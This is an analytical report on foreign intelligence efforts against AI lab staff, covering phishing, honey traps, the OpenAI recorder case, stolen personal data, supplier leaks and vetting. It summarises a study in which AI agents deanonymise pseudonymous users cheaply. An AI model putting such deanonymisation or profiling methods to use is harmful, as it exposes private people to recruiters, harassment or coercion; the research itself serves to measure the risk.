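In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that seemed to come from a senior Anthropic employee, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July, experts received similar emails in the names of a former State Department economist and Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official. The emails invited them to join an AI policy panel that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls. The senders later sent malware or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes the campaign, which the security company Proofpoint made public on 1 October.

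Proofpoint blamed a group it calls TA419, which it believes works in China's interest. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a reprinted Reuters report, says that Proofpoint relied on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence of the three, because any government interested in American AI policy would target much the same people. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

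Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it gains when people worry about phishing, but others confirmed part of its account. Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official, who said he had received an invitation in Parker's name. Parker knew of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name. Neither Engler nor Parker could confirm who had sent the messages.

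Fewer than ten people received the campaign's emails, and they seem to have been policy specialists, not lab employees. Proofpoint thought this suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The campaign involved lab staff mainly because the hackers impersonated one. The same trick would work against lab staff, with an email to an Anthropic researcher in the name of a well-known policy expert.

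Engler thought the email felt "slightly, nebulously off", checked with other people in the field and realised that he was dealing with an impostor. The hackers had used public information about who works on what, which was enough to produce a believable, though apparently imperfect, invitation.

### Approaches in person

An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a gym in New York in 2026. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt something was "off" and reported her to Google's security team, which told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

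The detail about the town suggests that she had looked him up beforehand, though it could be a coincidence. "Most likely" is the company's judgement, which outsiders cannot check. IANS's summary does not name a country that might have sent her.

A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain influence over someone, had nearly doubled in a year. This could reflect more spying or more reporting. For example, if employees faced 100 such approaches in each of two years, but reported 20 in the first year and 40 in the second because the company had trained them to, suspected cases would double with no increase in spying.

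A rise in reports of suspicious contacts does not necessarily mean a rise in spying. DCSA, the agency that vets people for clearances, also collects these reports from cleared contractors and universities. In its 2026 report, it counted more than 22,000 of them, down from about 32,000. Yet it identified about 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology, slightly up from more than 2,700. About 13 percent of reports led to an identified incident, compared with 8 percent before. These figures come from the defence industry and do not cover AI companies as such.

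The most prominent allegation concerns Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, the company that makes most advanced AI chips. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, writes that in November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. According to press reports that Ma cites, US officials believe that the MSS had recruited her and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing.

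Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security. Neither Ma nor IANS reports criminal charges against Huang or the executive.

The public evidence is thin for such a serious claim, and consists mostly of officials' descriptions of surveillance that outsiders cannot examine. Three House committee chairmen called the woman a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, but they were referring to the press reports and added no evidence of their own. Even if the officials are right about her, Huang may not have known or told her anything secret. The consequences for him are also somewhat unclear. Ma writes that the scandal brought him down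 as chief executive, but IANS still gave him that title in early December.

The allegation illustrates a problem that ordinary staff training does not solve. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start through a business introduction or a dating app, and by the time a security officer objects, an executive may be too attached to listen. An engineer who ignores a warning can lose access to a project, but few people at a company can restrict its chief executive's access.

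### Following people home

The clearest case of a foreign state allegedly watching technology workers involves Russia and a company that was apparently Palantir. Palantir sells data and AI software to armies and other customers, but is not an AI lab. An indictment in the case does not name the company, but describes it as a large, publicly traded technology and defence company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

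*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that Igor D'iu, a Russian national, entered the United States illegally from Mexico after someone recruited him on Telegram. His handlers allegedly sent him to cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto to photograph employees' laptop screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely to collect data from nearby employees. The court filings do not show whether the handlers obtained any data.

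The handlers also gave him "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. These listed relatives, career histories, home addresses and the person's "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu allegedly posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. Investigators found that all four addresses in his handlers' messages belonged to employees.

The packages match what Barr warned of when he announced the Equifax charges, but this case concerns a different country, and the published account doesn't show where the handlers got their information.

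The operation became known because D'iu followed a woman from the office for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to get away. She called the police, and he later told them that he had wanted to ask her on a date. In an affidavit of 29 October 2026, FBI agent Winston Wong dated the pursuit to 3 September and the wider conspiracy to between 31 July and 8 October. A grand jury has since indicted D'iu on charges of conspiring to act as an unregistered Russian agent, acting as one, interstate stalking and identity document fraud, but no trial jury has considered the case. Miller reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that D'iu has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November.

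The charges give good reason to think Russia was responsible, if the evidence is as prosecutors describe it. D'iu told investigators that his handlers said he was working for "the Motherland", and he received three cash payments of $15,000. But a handler on Telegram can claim to represent anyone, and Martin does not describe evidence that identifies the handlers or the Russian agency they worked for.

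Russia's aim is less clear. Notes on someone's weaknesses would help a recruiter, but chasing a woman down a motorway would not. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, described a state operation "to target and harass" employees because their company was helping Ukraine. The pursuit fits that description fairly well, but the café photographs look more like an attempt to steal data. D'iu may also have followed his instructions badly. The FBI said the case fitted Russia's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents", whose arrest does a spy service little harm.

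### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company estimated that the device had been there for about two days. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

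The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October. He had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had no permission to attend meetings in that room. Security footage showed him near the room on several earlier dates. The complaint alleges that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). In late September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt its memory card. They also asked about the specific device, including its MAC address, a hardware number meant to be unique to one machine.

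On 5 October, Alfozan allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag in another room with his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier, so the footage from 5 October seems more likely to show someone checking whether it was still there. Some accounts say the footage shows him planting it.

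If the complaint is accurate, the evidence that Alfozan planted the recorder is fairly strong. The MAC address is particularly hard to explain innocently, because someone unconnected to the device would have no reason to know it. But prosecutors charged him only with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty.

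The suggestion of Saudi involvement comes from the bail dispute. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that on 19 October Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, says the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI initiative. In May, the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed.

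Prosecutors also pointed out that Alfozan had one-way tickets to Riyadh for himself, his wife and his infant son for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bail bond. Tse asked, "Even if I set it at $10 million?" and likened the offer to a blank cheque.

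None of this shows that Saudi Arabia asked Alfozan to record anything. A government building its own AI industry might well offer an engineer a job, and it might help a citizen in an American jail whatever he had done. Alfozan could have planted the recorder for private reasons, such as impressing a future employer or profiting from what he heard. His contacts make Saudi involvement more plausible than it would be for an engineer without them, and they were good reasons to worry that he would leave the country.

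Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond after a second hearing on 24 November. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC's coverage.

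Before that hearing, prosecutors had also claimed that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). Investigators also found hundreds of audio files on his computer, but prosecutors say they are still trying to establish what he meant to do with them. These claims could support a charge of stealing secrets, but they do not identify a customer. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court set a hearing for 3 December.

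Officials had been less careful when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, used it to argue for "winning the global super intelligence race" and promised to protect American technology from "foreign threats", although the charge did not allege a foreign threat then and still doesn't.

### The one conviction

Of these cases, only that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has reached a verdict. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

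As in the Equifax indictment, the espionage charge concerns whom the theft was meant to benefit. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a spy had approached Ding, so the verdict alone does not show that one did. An employee can take secrets to another country for money or a better career and look for a buyer later.

That makes the case hard to place among the ways foreign services reach lab staff, but it is still the best evidence that someone inside a leading AI company took its secrets for a foreign country's benefit. Ding had a real job under his own name, so he avoided the difficulties that a fake applicant or a stranger in a gym would face.

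### What the companies have done

AI companies are hiring people who used to do counterintelligence for the government. Reuters compiled Fortune's figures from data by Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the workforce.

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

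Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The counts are probably more reliable for the trend than for exact numbers, since some people in Revelio's category may mainly track outside hackers. Part of the rise may also reflect how fast the labs have grown. But most of the 2026 hires must have come before the Nvidia scandal and the arrest at OpenAI, so the companies were already worried.

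The labs have also recruited senior people from the FBI and the intelligence agencies. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic has also hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

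AI labs have also restricted access to their offices and data. Constantin, citing a Financial Times report, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets.

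A rule like Anthropic's seems the most useful of these, because a spy service would have to recruit or coerce two people instead of one. If one employee in 100 would give in, and the service chose two at random, the chance that both would give in is one in 10,000. The real protection is weaker, since a colleague may approve a request without suspecting anything, or a recruited employee may choose a friend to approve it. Access rules also can't stop employees from passing on what they remember or overhear.

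Monitoring has limits too. The Korea Daily reports that since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to check employees' access records for suspicious activity. Facade was already running when Ding took more than 2,000 pages. OpenAI, by contrast, found the recorder within about two days, but the hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer raise the possibility that other recordings had gone unnoticed.

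Staff training has become more personal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. OpenAI's briefings reportedly describe an old Russian operation in which women arrived at American diplomats' hotel rooms with champagne. If the first attempt failed, other women were sent, and then men. Staff at leading labs also have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners cannot read them.

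Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. That would be unfair to those employees, and it might not improve security. A single man may be easier to charm, but a married man has more to lose if someone threatens to expose an affair, as Polish agents did to Irvin Scarbeck.

The advice to report odd approaches is better. The Google engineer and Engler both escaped because they felt something was wrong and told someone. Labs need employees to keep doing that, even when the story is embarrassing. People may be less willing to tell a security team about a foolish evening at a conference if that team also watches them for signs of disloyalty.

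Some of the loudest warnings come from people who sell protection. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed threats, said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. Both may be right, but their businesses do better when companies believe them. Constantin's and Ma's figures on where the labs have put their effort are more informative, because the labs waste their own effort if the alarm is mistaken.

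### The federal strike force and its successors

While the companies were adding staff, the Trump administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a unit that prosecuted technology theft, according to six people who spoke to the New York Times. The Justice and Commerce departments had set it up in early 2023, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A White House official did not deny the closure and cited "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions".

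The closure does not necessarily mean fewer prosecutions. The 25 cases were not a count of AI cases, and the Justice Department has since brought charges involving OpenAI and Palantir. On 5 November 2026, it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to stop foreign states, criminals and others from misusing advanced AI. That work overlaps with investigating theft but is not the same, and the new unit may take time to build the contacts and experience that the old one had.

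In a June memorandum, the president had told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by helping to vet their staff. Government checks could be very useful against applicants with false identities, because agencies can consult passport and intelligence records that a company cannot see. The checks would be less useful against people like Ding, who joined Google under his own name and then took its secrets.

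## What would stolen bulk data add to the risks AI lab staff face?

Nobody has shown that a recruiter used the OPM or Equifax records in any of the known approaches to technology workers. For most people at AI labs, those records would probably add little to the risk, because the thieves never had a file on them or the file is badly out of date. The main exception is the former officials the labs have been hiring. For everyone else, newer leaks and easier ways of searching what people post online probably matter more.

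Lab staff hardly face the risk that caused the greatest fear after the OPM theft, which was the exposure of undercover officers such as those in the CIA. AI researchers usually sign papers, speak at conferences and name their employer on LinkedIn, so a foreign service can draw up a fairly good staff list from public sources for free. Home addresses are less public, though the handlers of Igor D'iu, the man accused of watching Palantir staff for Russia, had found some.

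Stolen records could help an intelligence recruiter judge whether someone might accept an offer, but old money troubles are a poor guide to whether an engineer who is now well paid would accept. Small sums like those Chinese intelligence paid two Navy sailors are more likely to tempt a contractor paid by the task than such an engineer.

Pressure on relatives is a more serious danger, but China would rarely need American records for it, because its own authorities know far more than OPM did about families living in China. The OPM files would add most when the family tie is hard to see from China, for example when an American-born employee's wife has parents there.

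The old records may be most useful for impersonation, because an SF-86 lists referees, former colleagues and neighbours, and those facts stay true. The Equifax records could help someone pass an identity check. OODA Loop reports that most US agencies used to verify people by asking for details held by credit bureaus. In 2017, federal guidelines advised against this, but GAO later found that four of the six agencies it audited were still doing it. A lab's help desk would have the same weakness if it reset a password for any caller who knew an employee's birth date and Social Security number.

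### Who is in the old files

The stolen background files end in the summer of 2014 and, according to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, mainly cover people investigated since 2000. Someone who joined the Army at 18 that summer is about 30 now, so the files cover almost no applicants under about 30.

Younger staff may still appear in the stolen files as someone's relative. OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015) lists minor children and close contacts among those the theft may have affected. Applicants typically gave these people's names, addresses or birth dates, so a 24-year-old engineer whose mother held a clearance may be in the files as a 12-year-old.

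The stolen OPM files cover former officials best. Ma names several at the labs, including Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director who joined Anthropic's national security advisory council in 2025. Whether OPM held a file on any of them is not public, and agencies such as the CIA ran their own background checks. But many of the counterintelligence staff whom labs hired in 2026 probably worked for the government before 2014, so the stolen files may contain more about a lab's security team than about its researchers.

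That is a real concern, since security staff may know which approaches employees have reported and how the company monitors its systems. But they are also unusually hard targets, because they have known for a decade that China may have their files and recognising an approach is part of their job.

The Equifax records cover many more people than the OPM records but miss much of a young, international workforce. Anyone now under 27 was still a minor when the theft ended in July 2017. *Becoming Credit Visible*, a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that few people have a credit record before they turn 18, and that about a fifth of those who get a first record do so at 25 or later. Some people now in their early thirties would therefore have had no record in 2017. Most researchers who moved to the United States after the theft would be missing too.

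Even among Americans who were adults in 2017, the stolen Equifax records cover only about three in five. The intruders took details of about 147 million people, and the country had about 250 million adults.

| Person at an AI lab in late 2026 | In the stolen OPM files? | In the stolen Equifax records? |
|---|---|---|
| Former official, investigated between 2000 and mid-2014 | Very likely, unless an agency such as the CIA ran its own check | Probably |
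| American aged 45 who has worked only for private companies | Only if an applicant named them | Somewhat more likely than not |
| American aged 24 | Only as an applicant's relative or contact | Almost certainly not |
| Researcher who first came to the United States in 2020 | Only if an applicant named them as a foreign contact | Almost certainly not |
| British researcher in London | Only if an applicant named them as a foreign contact | Possibly, as the theft also affected people in Britain |

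### What has gone out of date

Eleanor Holmes Norton told The Washington Times (2015) that much of the OPM data was "permanent personal information", such as birth dates and fingerprints. Addresses, however, go out of date quickly. If one person in ten moves each year, 28 percent of people would still live at the address in a 2014 file, and 39 percent at an address from 2017. Young professionals probably move more often than that. Employers, phone numbers and debts change as well. Records of an old affair or past drug use stay accurate but usually become less damaging with time, as the 2025 clearance ruling about an affair 23 years earlier illustrates.

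The stolen details that stay accurate mostly identify people, while many of those that would help a recruiter assess someone are now out of date. The files may therefore be most useful now for matching newer records to the right person. *Warner, Norton, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Give Lifetime Protections to Federal Workers* (August 2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, argued that adversaries might be keeping the data for future operations. That makes sense for fingerprints, which could identify a former soldier at a border in 2040, but much less sense for a record of a 2013 car loan.

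### Leaks from the labs' suppliers

A foreign service can buy current information, as Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu officer, did through Ji Chaoqun. It can also use data that criminals have stolen, and two known leaks involve companies that supply AI labs with training data.

Mercor hires contractors to give feedback on AI models. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's past or present clients. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor told contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information.

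The size of the theft is in dispute. Mercor (2026) announced in June that the theft affected sensitive information on "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million contractors, and no data on its own employees. Contractors have filed at least seven lawsuits. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about the case, cites a complaint that alleges a much larger theft of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs and Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

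Both accounts could be true. If an interview takes up 300 megabytes, 3 terabytes would hold about 10,000 of them, or one for every 500 contractors. The candidate records could cover far more people, since 211 gigabytes is about 42 kilobytes per contractor, enough for a plain CV. Mercor may not count CVs as sensitive, but they would help a recruiter find people with useful skills.

The thieves seem to have wanted money. According to Fortune (2026), the hacking group Lapsus$ published samples of what it said was Mercor's data, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. By contrast, no confirmed batch of records from the OPM or Equifax thefts turned up for sale. Criminals who publish or sell data have little control over who ends up with it, so several governments could get copies without stealing the data themselves.

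Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta stopped using Mercor after a security review. Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, though it may not count Meta as one. Labs still rely on outside companies that hold personal details about very large numbers of workers.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes how Scale AI, another supplier of training data, left spreadsheets in public Google documents, where they could be read without any hacking. The spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' private email addresses, with labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files recorded pay disputes and the names of people "mistakenly banned". These records reveal far less than an SF-86, but a list of people with a grievance about money gives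 an intelligence recruiter a good place to start, and it is more recent than anything in the OPM files.

Both leaks exposed contractors, not lab employees. Most contractors presumably see only their own tasks, which limits what a spy could get by recruiting one. But some will know more, and others may later join a lab.

Government records remain at risk too. In October 2026, the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor for not applying an available fix. Much the same failure let intruders into Equifax. If the FBI records covered former staff, they could update the old OPM files on some people who now work at AI labs.

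### What language models change

Many people discuss their jobs, health or relationships online under a made-up name. A recruiter would find such posts useful, but identifying their writers used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could do it instead.

The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web access to work out who the person was. It identified 226 people correctly, or 67 percent. It was wrong about 25 and declined to guess on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

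The group also tested the agent on transcripts from people who had expected privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11 people, and nine of those names seemed to be right. The researchers had to check the matches by hand, so the number of correct ones is uncertain.

A separate method, designed for large collections, matched Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the true matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an adapted older technique. At the same accuracy, it found only 2.8 percent of the true matches when linking Reddit users across different film communities, where people reveal less about themselves than when they discuss their work.

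Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News test was easier than real life, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They expect the share of correct answers to fall for more careful users, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. The agent guessed wrongly about 7.4 percent of the people in the test. At that rate, if it examined 1,000 users who were more careful and identified only 100 correctly, it would also give wrong names for about 74 others. Only 57 percent of its answers would then be right, and a recruiter who relied on them might confront someone with a stranger's secret.

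The danger for lab staff is still considerable. Hacker News users with LinkedIn pages probably resemble AI engineers more than the general public. Running such an agent once for each of 5,000 employees would cost $20,000 at $4 per run, while a human investigator spending three hours on each employee would need about eight years. Staff who complain about their employer under a made-up name should assume someone may be able to connect the complaint to them.

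Cheaper analysis also weakens the old doubt that China could use all the data it had stolen. If a language model could read an OPM file for ten cents, it could read all 21.5 million for about $2 million. It could also handle misspelt names and inconsistent forms, which were among the harder problems in 2015.

But a model can't bring a 2014 file up to date or make people more willing to spy. It helps more with phishing, where an intelligence service can write to thousands of people without sending anyone to meet them.

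### The limits of the bulk-data rule

The United States now restricts the lawful sale of such data. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes the Data Security Program, often called the bulk-data rule, as "effectively export controls" on personal information. The program covers government-related data and large collections of sensitive personal data, including genetic, location, biometric, health and financial data. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties such as audits and annual reports followed on 5 October.

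National Law Review's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Rule* (2025) lists the six "countries of concern" as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ Data Security Program compliance* (2025), American organisations may not sell covered data to them. The rule also restricts access by employees, suppliers and investors in those countries, and organisations that give them access must meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

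The rule restricting bulk data sales to Chinese companies should make some kinds of spying harder. Location records may be the most valuable data a foreign intelligence service could buy about lab staff, because they are recent and can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. Without the rule, a Chinese company might have bought these records for a whole city.

The rule does much less against a small purchase through someone in the United States. Ji bought nine reports while he was a student in Chicago, which is not a bulk purchase, and the data brokers would have had no obvious reason to think his customer was an intelligence officer in China. The rule also leaves out Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states, although the New York Times named Persian Gulf states among the sources of the threat to AI companies.

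The rule regulates transactions, so it can't recover stolen data or stop hackers from taking more. American companies can still collect their customers' location and health data, which hackers could steal. LinkedIn pages are also still free to read. The rule is worth having, but labs can't rely on it to stop a foreign service from looking up their staff.

### Asking staff for their secrets

Labs could respond by vetting applicants and staff more closely. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. Deeper checks might find an applicant with a false identity or an employee with ruinous debts, but they would also create a single collection of people's weaknesses, like the one OPM had in 2014.

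Some labs may be unable to keep such records safe. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their concerns were about the company's technology, not its personnel files, but a company that struggles to protect its research would also struggle to protect its employees' confessions. Two people said that OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

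How long a lab keeps the records matters as much as how well it guards them. If thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing a collection each year, they have about a 4 percent chance over two years and a 45 percent chance over 30. OPM faces this risk again. *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM's health records collection plan* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the agency plans to collect details of federal workers' and their relatives' health insurance claims and keep them for 30 years. Senate Democrats warned that this could expose workers to another breach.

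Vetting can also encourage people to hide things. Someone who admits to an affair can still get a government clearance, and can contest a refusal. An employee at a private lab usually has no such assurance, and might lose access to a project, or the job, without explanation after admitting to a gambling debt. The employee therefore has good reason to hide the debt, which a recruiter can then use as leverage.

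Suppose 100 employees at a lab each have a secret that a foreign service could threaten to tell their employer. Perhaps ten would tell the lab themselves if it punished people for doing so, and perhaps 70 would if it credibly promised not to, so the promise would cut the number exposed to that threat from 90 to 30. But the lab would then hold 70 people's secrets, and someone who stole its records could still threaten to tell a spouse or a newspaper, so the promise helps a lot more if the lab keeps few details.

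The best compromise is probably for the lab to ask narrow questions, and only of people with access to its most valuable secrets, such as unreleased models. The lab could record its decision and delete the answers. It could also promise in writing not to fire an employee just for reporting a debt, a threat or a strange approach. It would sometimes have to restrict that person's access for a while, but it could do so without cutting their pay.

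If the government did the checks, as the president's June memorandum proposed, the lab would not need to hold the answers itself, because an agency could return only a yes or a no. But the government would still hold the answers, and hackers have already stolen 21.5 million people's files from it.

### The cost of suspecting foreign-born staff

Treating everyone with family in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia as a risk would be the easiest way for a lab to vet staff, but also one of the worst. It has some basis, since Xu generally looked for people with ties to China and governments do put pressure on relatives. But very few people with such ties will ever spy, even if they are more likely to than their colleagues.

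A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 have close relatives in a country that spies on it. Four employees would pass on secrets, and three of them have such relatives. An employee with such relatives is therefore nine times as likely to be a spy as one without. Yet 997 of the 1,000 are innocent, and removing them all would still leave one spy. Losing a quarter of its staff would also do any lab more damage than most spies could.

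Quieter forms of suspicion also do harm. A researcher whose colleagues exclude her from meetings because of where she was born may well leave, perhaps for a competitor abroad. If she stays, she has a grievance, and disgruntlement is one of the more common motives among known spies. A recruiter could then tell her that her own country values her more, much as a Saudi royal allegedly told Abdulrahman Alfozan before his arrest at OpenAI.

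Suspicion also makes people less likely to ask for help. Janos Szmolka and David Zheng, who both had family abroad, eventually helped the FBI against the people who had approached them. Someone who expects to lose their job for having relatives abroad has little reason to do the same.

Limits on access avoid much of this unfairness if they apply to everyone. Requiring two employees to approve a download protects against a bribed American as well as a threatened immigrant. The bulk-data rule similarly depends mainly on where people are and which government controls them, not where they were born.

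Staff with family abroad may also need extra support, such as a named person to call if an official visits their parents. A lab can do little to protect those parents, but it can promise that an employee who reports such a visit will keep their job, even if the lab has to change what they work on.
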